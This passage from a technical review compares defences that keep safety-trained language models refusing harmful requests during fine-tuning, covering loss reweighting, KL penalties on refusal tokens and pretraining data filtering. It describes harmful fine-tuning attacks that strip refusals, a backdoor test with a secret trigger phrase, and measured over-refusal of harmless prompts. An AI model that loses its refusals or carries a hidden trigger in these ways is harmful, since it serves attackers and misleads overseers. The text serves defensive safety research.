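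There are also reasons to expect the protection to fail. DFT has the same feedback as Antibody, since a token gains weight as it becomes more probable. If updates from other tokens raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.001 to 0.018, DFT would need only 13 times as many steps as standard SFT to reach 0.5, instead of 128 times as many. Once a harmful answer has begun, its next words may also be quite probable, and DFT would give them nearly full weight.

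The accident would also have a cost, because the weight depends on surprise and not on harm. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that an unlikely token may be an error or exactly what the model needs to learn. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, criticise DFT for neglecting unlikely tokens that teach new behaviour. Their alternative gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability:

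$$w_t = p_t\left[\log\frac{0.93}{0.07} - \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right]_+$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. A token of probability 0.001 gets 1/500 of the weight of a token of probability 0.5 under DFT, and about 1/136 under InfoSFT. InfoSFT should therefore learn a new answer format faster than DFT, but it would also learn "Sure" faster.

Jia and colleagues' own method, TrimSFT, would go further than DFT in the other direction. It bases each training token's weight on how far the token's raw score is above or below that of the highest-scoring alternative. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.001 and the first word of a refusal has 0.9, the weight is so close to zero that TrimSFT effectively masks "Sure".

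A direct test would train Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful pairs from the 2023 attack with each of these weights. All of these methods also slow learning by shrinking the total loss, so the test would need a standard SFT run for comparison, with a lower learning rate chosen to reach the same task performance.

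## Penalties that hold risky examples and refusal tokens near the aligned model

Antibody and gradient-based selection protect refusals by limiting what a model learns from particular examples. A developer can also add a penalty for moving away from the aligned model that is stronger on risky material, as STAR-DSS does with its KL term. Some penalties cover every possible next token, while others cover only the words of a refusal. When all the training data are harmful, the penalty seems to provide nearly all the protection, and lowering the weight of the harmful targets adds little by itself.

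### Moving weight from training to a penalty

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use a risk score $s$ from 0 to 1 to divide the loss between SFT and a KL penalty. They call this adaptive regularization:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s$$

| Batch | Risk score | SFT weight | KL weight | KL weight per unit of SFT weight |
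|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| High risk | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 6.1 |

Relative to the training loss, the penalty is about 38 times as strong in the high-risk batch. Even at $s=1$, harmful data keep a tenth of their normal SFT weight.

The score can come from a judge that grades answers from 1 to 5, or from a small linear classifier that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.9, meaning it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. The classifier added no measurable training time, while the judge added 17.5%.

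The paper allows one score per example or per batch, but the method needs a separate score for each example to work well on mixed data. With 5% harmful data and batches of eight, about 70% of harmful examples share a batch with seven harmless ones. If the batch score were the average, such a batch would score about 0.125, and the harmful example would keep 80% of its SFT weight.

A classifier that reads only the prompt also can't distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal of the same request. This may have affected the team's backdoor test, where half of the 300 training examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Without the secret phrase, standard SFT cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ASR from 17.0% to 3.3%, but adaptive regularization cut it only to 12.3%, probably because the penalty also limited how much the model learned from the refusals. Adaptive regularization did protect against the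 phrase, with an ASR of 13.0%, compared with 93.3% for standard SFT.

### Discounting a target and preserving a refusal

Lowering the weight of a harmful target slows the model's learning, while a penalty can reverse it. Suppose the training data answer a harmful request with "Sure", but the aligned model would start with "I", as in "I cannot". Let $p$ be the fine-tuned model's probability for "I" and $q$ the aligned model's. One training step then pushes the raw score of "I" by an amount proportional to

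$$-(1-\beta)\,p + \beta\,(q - p)$$

This uses the KL formula from Goel and colleagues' implementation notes, which weights the divergence by the aligned model's probabilities, whereas their main definition uses the fine-tuned model's.

SFT always pushes "I" down, because raising "Sure" lowers its competitors, and the most likely competitor loses the most. The KL term pushes "I" up as soon as it is less likely than it was in the aligned model. In the following example, the aligned model gave "I" a probability of 0.90 and "Sure" 0.02, and fine-tuning has already moved them to 0.40 and 0.55.

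| Treatment | Push on "Sure" | Push on "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | +0.45 | −0.40 |
| SFT weight of 0.1, no penalty | +0.045 | −0.040 |
| SFT weight of 0.1, KL weight of 0.9 | −0.43 | +0.41 |

With the penalty, training at this position would settle at a probability of 0.118 for "Sure" and 0.81 for "I". Removing the example would stop it from changing either probability but wouldn't restore the probability of "I".

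### Results for adaptive regularization

The main test fine-tunes five models for 20 passes on 300 harmful pairs from HEx-PHI. A separate test trains them on GSM8K with no harmful data. All figures are percentages, and the ASRs are measured on HEx-PHI.

| Model | ASR before training | ASR, harmful data: SFT | ASR, harmful data: adaptive | ASR, GSM8K: SFT | ASR, GSM8K: adaptive | GSM8K accuracy before training | GSM8K accuracy: SFT | GSM8K accuracy: adaptive |
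|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.35 | 97.27 | 1.67 | 29.00 | 19.00 | 86.66 | 65.81 | 69.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 96.92 | 3.67 | 12.33 | 2.67 | 79.38 | 73.62 | 77.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.00 | 96.27 | 6.67 | 10.67 | 1.00 | 72.55 | 62.77 | 65.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.05 | 96.92 | 5.69 | 14.33 | 11.67 | 89.16 | 74.07 | 78.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.72 | 96.91 | 9.06 | 14.00 | 13.33 | 64.67 | 66.64 | 70.21 |

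The paper describes HEx-PHI as a set of 300 instructions, so the harmful-data test apparently uses the same requests for training and testing. This makes the test easier for the defence, because the penalty has acted on exactly those prompts, so the results on other test sets are more useful. After the same training, the average share of harmful answers was 9.5% on HarmBench (85.3% for standard SFT) and 10.5% on SORRY-Bench (74.5% for standard SFT).

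Standard SFT made four of the five models less accurate at mathematics than they were before fine-tuning, so any method that keeps a model close to its starting point will look good by comparison on this task.

A penalty based on risk also has limits when the training data are clean mathematics. A maths problem should get a low risk score and therefore only a light penalty, and Phi's ASR still rose from 1.35% to 19.00%. Protection was also uneven on identity-shifting data, which contain no harmful text. On Qwen2.5-7B, ASR was 22.8% after standard SFT and 16.0% after adaptive regularization.

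Goel and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into Alpaca, making up 1% to 9% of the data. Standard SFT gave ASRs of 63% to 95%, and adaptive regularization gave 1% to 9%. The average win rate on Alpaca prompts fell from 71% to 69%. However, on three of the models, the ASR for Qi and colleagues' constrained objective is exactly 4.00 points above the ASR for adaptive regularization in 14 of 15 comparisons. Separate training runs would almost never produce this pattern by chance, so the comparison needs an independent re-run.

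### Fixed weights work equally well on harmful data

The team also trained two models on the 300 harmful pairs with fixed loss weights. With an SFT weight of 0.1 and a KL weight of 0.9, the ASR was 9.3% on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.06% and 6.67% under adaptive regularization. Similar results are expected because every example has a risk score near 1, which makes the adaptive weights almost the same as the fixed ones. The uniformly high scores also explain why the judge and the classifier gave ASRs within about 0.3 points of each other on this data.

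When the weights were reversed, to 0.9 for SFT and 0.1 for KL, the ASR exceeded 89%. Every setting in the grid included a KL penalty, so the results don't directly separate the effect of the penalty from that of the lower SFT weight. But AdamW mostly cancels a constant factor in the loss, so the lower SFT weight must work mainly by making the penalty relatively stronger.

Adaptive weights should be more useful on mixed data, where a heavy fixed penalty could slow learning on harmless examples. The fixed-weight runs used only harmful data, so they can't show how much task performance the adaptive rule preserves.

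### PACT and the fifty safety tokens

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, apply a penalty to only 50 tokens and keep the ordinary loss on all the training data. Their method, PACT, finds these tokens by comparing an aligned model with its base model. The aligned model first answers harmful questions. At each position in its answers, both models predict the next token from the same preceding text. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary then gets the average difference between its two probabilities:

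$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{aligned}}(v) - p_{\text{base}}(v)\big]$$

PACT keeps the 50 tokens with the largest differences. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "'m", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or", "but" and the comma. The list therefore reflects how Qwen words its refusals. Many of the listed tokens have no connection to safety by themselves.

The team tested whether the tokens matter by changing the tokens' raw scores in the base model while it answered harmful requests. Adding 5 to each score cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had almost no effect. But adding 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 148, which could also make the model refuse harmless requests. The experiment didn't test for this because it used only harmful ones.

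### How PACT constrains the tokens

At each response position $t$, PACT multiplies the aligned model's probability $q_t(v)$ for each safety token by $d(v)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$r_t(v) = \frac{q_t(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} q_t(u)\,d(u)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 3 \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in S} r_t(v)\log\frac{r_t(v)}{\tilde p_t(v)}$$

$S$ is the set of 50 tokens, $T$ is the number of response positions, and $\tilde p_t$ is the fine-tuned model's distribution restricted to $S$.

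Restricting a distribution to a set of tokens normally includes rescaling it to sum to 1. The penalty would then preserve the balance among refusal tokens but not their probability compared with other tokens, such as "Sure". Suppose the set contained only "I" and "can", with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20. If fine-tuning made "Sure" much more likely and cut them to 0.06 and 0.02, their rescaled probabilities would stay at 0.75 and 0.25, and the penalty wouldn't change.

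In practice, PACT preserved more than this. In the team's plots, the average raw score of the safety tokens at the first four positions fell much less than under standard SFT. Shared parameters could explain this, or the code may skip the rescaling. But without rescaling, the penalty would push the model towards refusal words throughout every maths solution, which is hard to reconcile with PACT's good GSM8K results. Other researchers can check this in the team's published code.

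PACT also changes what the aligned model reads, because even an aligned model often continues a harmful answer once it has begun. The method mixes in the aligned model's predictions from the response alone, without the prompt. The share of this second view is

$$c_t = \sigma(I_{\text{ft}} - I_{\text{no prompt}})$$

where $I$ is the fraction of the 50 tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability within the set. $I_{\text{ft}}$ comes from the fine-tuned model with the prompt, and $I_{\text{no prompt}}$ from the aligned model without it. A larger value means the model is less sure which safety token comes next. For example, if the fine-tuned model needs ten tokens and the aligned model two, the values are 0.20 and 0.04, and the share is 0.54. The share can vary only between about 0.29 and 0.71, so the second view has a substantial effect at the start of every response, including harmless ones.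 Its influence fades later in the response.

### Results on three tasks and four model families

The main tests use 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's ASR was 1.60% on StrongREJECT and 7.00% on HarmBench, both of which are sets of harmful requests.

| Model and task | StrongREJECT: SFT | StrongREJECT: PACT | HarmBench: SFT | HarmBench: PACT | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: PACT |
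|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 71.25 | 9.27 | 94.50 | 29.50 | 81.65 | 80.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST2 | 92.65 | 6.39 | 95.00 | 20.50 | 95.87 | 92.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AGNEWS | 83.71 | 5.75 | 95.00 | 13.50 | 89.90 | 89.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.47 | 0.96 | 87.00 | 0.00 | 75.59 | 75.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 63.26 | 1.28 | 77.00 | 4.00 | 46.40 | 44.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 89.46 | 12.14 | 86.00 | 14.50 | 75.74 | 79.76 |

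PACT prevented most of the damage to safety on all four models, usually with little loss of task performance. Wang and colleagues' claim that it comes close to the original safety level is true of the Llama models but not of Qwen, whose HarmBench attack success rate after GSM8K training was four times its original value.

The team varied the harmful fraction only for Qwen on AGNEWS. With 5% harmful data, PACT cut the HarmBench ASR from 93.00% to 9.00%. On clean data, where standard SFT had done almost no harm, PACT lowered the ASR only from 8.00% to 6.00% and reduced accuracy from 90.90% to 88.60%.

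The ablation adds PACT's components in turn, on AGNEWS with 10% harmful data:

| Penalty | StrongREJECT ASR | HarmBench ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 36.74 | 73.00 | 89.30 |
| KL on the 50 tokens | 25.88 | 69.00 | 88.50 |
| Weights from $d(v)$ added | 18.85 | 51.50 | 89.20 |
| Predictions without the prompt added | 6.71 | 10.50 | 88.70 |
| Fading influence of those predictions added | 5.75 | 13.50 | 89.10 |

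Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens lowered the HarmBench ASR by only 4 points, while using the predictions without the prompt as the reference lowered it by 41. The ablation has no run that combines this reference with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, which would show whether the restriction to 50 tokens is needed.

### A fixed list of refusal words

Safety token regularization, from Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, needs no search for tokens. The developer picks words that are common in refusals, and the experiments use "I", "cannot" and "can't", alone or in combination. The penalty is the squared change in each word's raw score $z$ since the start of fine-tuning, averaged over the positions in the sequence:

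$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{k}\big(z^{\text{aligned}}_{t,k} - z^{\text{ft}}_{t,k}\big)^2$$

Probabilities depend on the differences between raw scores, so a token's probability can change even if its own score stays fixed. If "I" has a score of 10 and "Sure" has 5, "I" is about 148 times as likely. Fine-tuning could raise "Sure" to 15 while "I" stays at 10, which would make "Sure" about 148 times as likely as "I" while the penalty remained zero.

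The method still protected refusals well. These are the percentages of answers that a safety classifier judged harmful:

| Model and data | Before training | Standard SFT | Penalty on "I" | Penalty on "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 0.0 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 1.4 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful pairs | 0.0 | 62.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, 100 harmful pairs | 12.7 | 47.3 | 13.5 | 7.7 |

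The Alpaca rows use LoRA with a rank of 32, which controls how many parameters it trains. On Llama-3-8B, a combined penalty on "I" and "cannot" lowered the harmful share to 4.0%, below the original model's 12.7%. In a separate comparison, the penalty raised the loss on held-out data only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.80–0.81, so the model apparently learned the new task almost as well as it did without the penalty.

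But Bach and Tran also found that penalising changes to randomly chosen tokens improved safety, so part of the benefit must come from resisting change in general. Results on common-sense questions also suggest this. Compared with standard SFT, the penalty raised average accuracy from 50.8% to 67.5% at a LoRA rank of 32, but only from 66.8% to 67.8% at a rank of 16. Standard SFT seems to have become unstable at the higher rank, and the penalty stabilised it. These runs can't show whether the penalty affected safety, since every model's ASR was at or near zero.

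### Refusals that turn harmful

SAFEHOLD, a defence for models that write code, shows that a likely refusal opening isn't enough. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful examples about cyberattacks, then grouped 110 harmful test requests by the probability that the model would start with a refusal:

| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Began with a refusal, then turned harmful |
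|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even in the highest group, more than two-thirds of the answers became harmful. This differs from the 2023 attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the damage was concentrated in the opening tokens. Elsewhere, Tian and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning made refusal openings much less likely, so both kinds of failure can occur.

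SAFEHOLD leaves the user's training loss at full weight and adds two losses on eight trusted harmful prompts. One is a KL penalty on the first response token, over the whole vocabulary. This directly protects a refusal's probability against "Sure", which PACT's rescaled penalty and a fixed raw score don't. The other is ordinary SFT on a complete refusal two sentences long. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{opening}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

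The team trained five models on 300 general harmful pairs and averaged the ASR over three sets of harmful coding requests. HumanEval measures the share of programming problems that a model solves. Over-refusal is the share of 249 harmless XSTest prompts that a model fully refuses.

| Treatment | ASR | Over-refusal | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.03 | 4.34 | 41.95 |
| Standard SFT | 95.08 | 58.95 | 38.17 |
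| KL on the opening only | 71.91 | 13.57 | 36.71 |
| Complete refusal only | 43.34 | 5.78 | 40.73 |
| KL and first refusal token | 61.68 | 4.90 | 41.71 |
| KL and complete refusal | 23.05 | 2.73 | 48.41 |

These results are strong evidence that a defence can protect refusals without giving harmful targets less weight. They also show that the opening of a refusal protects little by itself, since training on the whole refusal rather than only its first token lowered the ASR by almost 39 points. A stronger KL penalty was no substitute for the remaining tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, raising the penalty's weight from 0.6 to 1.5 cut the ASR from 76.67% to 47.22%, but raising it to 3.0 increased the ASR to 92.39%.

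SAFEHOLD made the models safer than they were before fine-tuning, so it does more than preserve existing refusals. Training on a complete refusal at every update teaches the model to refuse more, much as the trusted refusals in BDS do. The rise in HumanEval scores is harder to explain, because neither the harmful pairs nor the refusals teach programming.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A penalty that favours refusal words could make a model refuse too often, but SAFEHOLD's final models refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the original models, by an average of about four in 249. Only Mistral-7B refused more, with its rate rising from 4.82% to 5.62%, or two prompts. Standard SFT's 58.95% refusal rate on harmless prompts is a poor baseline, since it's strange for models that answer 95% of harmful requests to refuse more than half of the harmless ones.

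The low rate depends on the settings, however. Halfway through training, after 300 updates, over-refusal averaged 10.52%, more than twice the original rate. Changing the weight on the complete refusal also raised it:

| Weight on the complete refusal | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.55 | 13.33 |
| 1 | 23.05 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 37.64 | 15.66 |

Oddly, both a lighter and a heavier weight make the models refuse more harmless prompts and answer more harmful ones. Chance variation between training runs may partly explain this, and repeated runs at each weight would show how much. The team also compared these weights on the same test sets as its main results, so a provider with other data may not get a rate of 2.73%.

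Bach and Tran don't test over-refusal, and neither adaptive regularization nor PACT includes it among its main results. SAFEHOLD is tested on XSTest and HumanEval, but neither covers legitimate security work, such as writing a tool to scan one's own network for weaknesses. These are the requests a code model is most likely to refuse wrongly, because they can look very similar to the malicious requests it has learned to refuse.

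## Comparisons of removal and weighting in pretraining

Fine-tuning datasets are usually small, so it is hard to measure how much useful material is lost when data is removed. In pretraining, where a model first learns language from billions of tokens, researchers can train a new model with each method and compare what each fails to learn. In these experiments, removal worked better than graded weights, and selecting tokens mostly worked better than selecting documents. However, the graded weights were so mild that the results are limited evidence about stronger downweighting.

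### Reward-weighted training in 2023

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted to stop the models from producing toxic language, personal information and Python code that breaks the PEP8 style guide. An automatic scorer gave each sentence or line of code a reward $R$. For toxicity, $R$ was minus the probability of toxicity according to Detoxify. For personal information and PEP8 violations, it was minus the number detected per character.

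The team compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Filtering deleted documents with a low average reward and repeated the remaining ones until the model had seen the same number of tokens. Removal therefore didn't shorten the training, as it did in the harmful-only test of STAR-DSS. Reward-weighted regression kept all the text and multiplied the loss on each segment by

$$w = e^{R/\beta}$$

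A smaller $\beta$ gives a stronger reduction. Advantage-weighted regression is similar but first subtracts a predicted reward from $R$. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens in bad segments. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, trains on all segments, and generates text after the "good" marker.

These are the weights that the formula gives for some invented segments, with the values of $\beta$ that the team used:

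| Segment | Reward | $\beta$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a toxicity probability of 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Sentence with a toxicity probability of 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 100-character sentence containing one name | −0.01 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 40-character line of code with one style fault | −0.025 | 10 | 0.998 |

For personal information and code style, the weights were so close to 1 that reward-weighted training was almost the same as ordinary training. For toxicity, even the worst sentence kept 37% of its weight, so weighting could reduce the odds that a perfectly fitted model would produce such a sentence at a given point by a factor of at most 2.7. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of generated text by a factor of 13, from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

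It is therefore unsurprising that both weighted methods reduced unwanted output only slightly. Filtering was the best or second-best method on every task. A fairer test of downweighting would use a much smaller $\beta$, such as 0.1, at which a sentence with a toxicity probability of 0.5 would keep less than 1% of its weight.

### What filtering cost in capability

Korbak and colleagues estimated general capability from the KL divergence between each model's predictions and those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model (or a related code model for the Python task). By this measure, filtering reduced capability more than any other method on the personal information and Python tasks. The team acknowledges that the measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, and filtering did better on the practical tests. On HumanEval, it was the only alternative to ordinary training that matched it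 when models had 100 attempts at each problem.

The team also fine-tuned the language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table gives average scores for the models from the toxicity and personal-information experiments. A model with no pretraining scored 53.4.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity | Personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
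| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |

Filtering lost about one point. Reward weighting seems to have lost 14 points in the toxicity experiment, but weights between 0.37 and 1 are unlikely to have caused such a large drop. That run used batches of 1,024, compared with 64 for ordinary training and filtering, so it made a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens, at the same learning rate. In the personal-information experiment, where all the methods used batches of 64, reward weighting lost two points, which is within the variation between fine-tuning runs. The team chose batch sizes by training loss rather than arbitrarily, but the 14-point drop still can't be attributed to the weights.

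Filtering was also at a disadvantage because it selected whole documents by their average score, so a long document could pass with several toxic sentences in it. The weighted methods and conditional training worked on single segments. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), calls this difference between filtering and conditional training "an unfortunate mismatch".

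### Labelling tokens for removal

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) directly compared removing documents with removing tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and tried to keep the models from learning medicine without harming related knowledge such as biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, which models of this size are too weak to show.

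To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One language model described each feature in words, and another picked out the 600 features whose descriptions were medical. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not only "catheter".

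Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. Rathi and Radford therefore used the labels to train a small classifier on top of two 224-million-parameter models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. The classifier needs both directions because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security, and the words that show which may come after it. On web pages held out from training, the classifier's F1 score was 0.894. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1.

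Token-level labels may not be necessary. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers by giving every token the label of its sentence or document, and these were only marginally worse as filters. A developer who has a guardrail verdict for each fine-tuning example could try the same approach to get token scores.

### Masking a token and hiding it

Rathi and Radford tried two treatments for flagged tokens. The first is ordinary token masking, and the second also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

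Suppose a page contains the sentence "The clinic gave her metformin, and her blood sugar fell", and the classifier flags only "metformin". Under masking, the model isn't trained to predict that word, but it still sees the word while learning to predict "blood sugar fell", so it can still learn what the drug does. If a placeholder hides the word, the model learns only that the clinic gave her something and her blood sugar fell. Hiding therefore protects more when the classifier misses nearby words, but it makes the remaining text less coherent.

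The difference was large when Rathi and Radford tried to restore the medical knowledge by fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers. They measured how much text each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Masking required about twice as much text as document removal, and hiding required nearly nine times as much. All three required more than RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted subject.

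TOSS masks the loss on risky tokens in fine-tuning, and it would be useful to compare it with a version that also replaced those tokens with a placeholder in the input. The model would then learn to continue from the placeholder instead of from an opening such as "Sure, here is", and a provider could prevent users from typing the placeholder. This might protect against users who supply the opening themselves, although the model could still learn the harmful content and produce it after other openings.

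### Comparing the methods at equal cost

A stricter filter removes more medical knowledge but also damages more biology, so comparing one document filter with one token filter would not show which method is better. Rathi and Radford varied both thresholds so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Among models that predicted medical text equally badly, those trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering. This design is much fairer than the fixed 10% limit in the comparison of TOSS with SEAL, because each method can remove as much as it needs.

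For the tests of model size, they instead chose the threshold that gave each classifier its best F1 score. They expressed the results as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, the slowdown is 30. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document removal and over 7,000 with hidden tokens. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods.

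The figure of 7,000 needs some caution because it seems to rest on extending the trend beyond the data. The computation for this kind of training grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so 7,000 times less would correspond to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model in the series has 61 million. The figure also doesn't come from models matched on retained performance. The direction of the effect is more certain because other tests support it. The largest models with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams. Compared with unfiltered models, they scored slightly lower on biology and about the same on other subjects.

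When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in classifier errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold to flag more text could compensate for a poor classifier in larger models, but it also reduced performance on everything else.

### Teaching refusals after filtering

A model without medical knowledge may be unable to recognise medical questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by further training their largest chat models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary Alpaca instructions. They then measured refusals on new questions of both kinds, over three training runs.

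The model trained with hidden tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary instructions notably more often. The model trained with masked tokens refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document removal worked badly because the resulting model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

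Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why masking didn't help, since medical words stay in the model's input throughout pretraining and would therefore be familiar. It also implies that the filtered model can't make finer distinctions. In a separate test, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

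Refusals in a normal safety-trained model have to work differently, because the model usually knows how to answer the harmful request and its wording is familiar. A closer parallel to these refusals may be earlier studies that Rathi and Radford cite, which found that removing toxic text from pretraining made models worse at recognising toxicity.

### Filtering baselines in DETER

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine and FineWeb-Edu. Its method removes medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes one step that makes the most clearly medical documents less probable. The paper calls this suppression and compares it with document removal alone and with hidden tokens.

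Their document filter removed 20% of all tokens. They set its threshold to catch nearly all medical documents, and it removed 99% of them, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. The token filter hid 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last three columns show how many million tokens of medical papers were needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

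| Parameters | Medical: documents | Medical: tokens | Biology: documents | Biology: tokens | Recovery: documents | Recovery: tokens | Recovery: suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

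Token filtering removed about twice as much medical knowledge by this measure, but it also did about twice as much damage to biology. In the largest models, medical loss rose by 2.9 units for each unit of biology loss with document removal and by 3.0 with token filtering. The ratios are similarly close at the other sizes. These results don't reproduce the clear advantage Rathi and Radford found for token filtering, but they don't refute it either. Glarou and Jaggi chose the 15% rate to match the general performance of their suppression method, not that of document removal.

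Each fine-tuning step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest model recovered in only two or three steps after document removal and five or six after token filtering. Even after suppression, recovery took only about 51 steps.

But matching the loss on medical papers didn't restore the missing knowledge. When the 521-million-parameter model with document removal reached that point, its loss on medical answers was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than before the fine-tuning. With token filtering, the gap fell only from 2.64 to 2.34. The models probably learned the style and common vocabulary of medical papers much faster than the facts. A safety test based only on the loss on harmful text could mislead in the same way.

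### What applies to fine-tuning

Filtering pretraining data works because a model can't easily learn what its data don't contain. A safety-trained model already has the harmful knowledge, and the developer wants it to keep refusing to use that knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken those refusals even after the developer removes every harmful example. These pretraining experiments have no equivalent of that problem, so they can't show whether removal is enough to protect refusals.

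Removing data may also hurt performance more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi could discard a fifth of their corpus, much of it harmless, without raising the loss on the kinds of documents they kept. Web text is plentiful and repetitive, but a hospital with 2,000 training examples may have no substitute for the 50 that discuss overdoses. In that case, masking or downweighting would be more useful than the pretraining results suggest.

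The timing of safety training matters too. Korbak and colleagues also switched some models from ordinary pretraining to conditional training partway through. On personal information, the unwanted-output score was 0.0013 with conditional training from the start, 0.0018 with a switch halfway, and 0.0023 with a switch for only the last tenth of pretraining. Developers usually add refusals even later, after the model has learned from a huge amount of text in which questions get answers. This may be one reason a few fine-tuning updates can undo refusals.

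## Whether a small weight still protects after long training

A developer could use much smaller weights than those in the pretraining experiments, but any weight above zero leaves the harmful example in the loss. Each pass over the data then makes the harmful answer a little more probable, and enough passes might teach it anyway. Research on importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a chosen number, confirms that this happens in very long training. Fine-tuning runs are usually much shorter, so the weights should still matter, but a short run might still teach the model the harmful answer.

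### Weights that fade and deletions that last

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They reduced the weight of one class by factors of up to 256 and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network classified a photograph as a dog. The effect then faded, and for most weights the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

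The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle, so the weights would still have affected a run of normal length.

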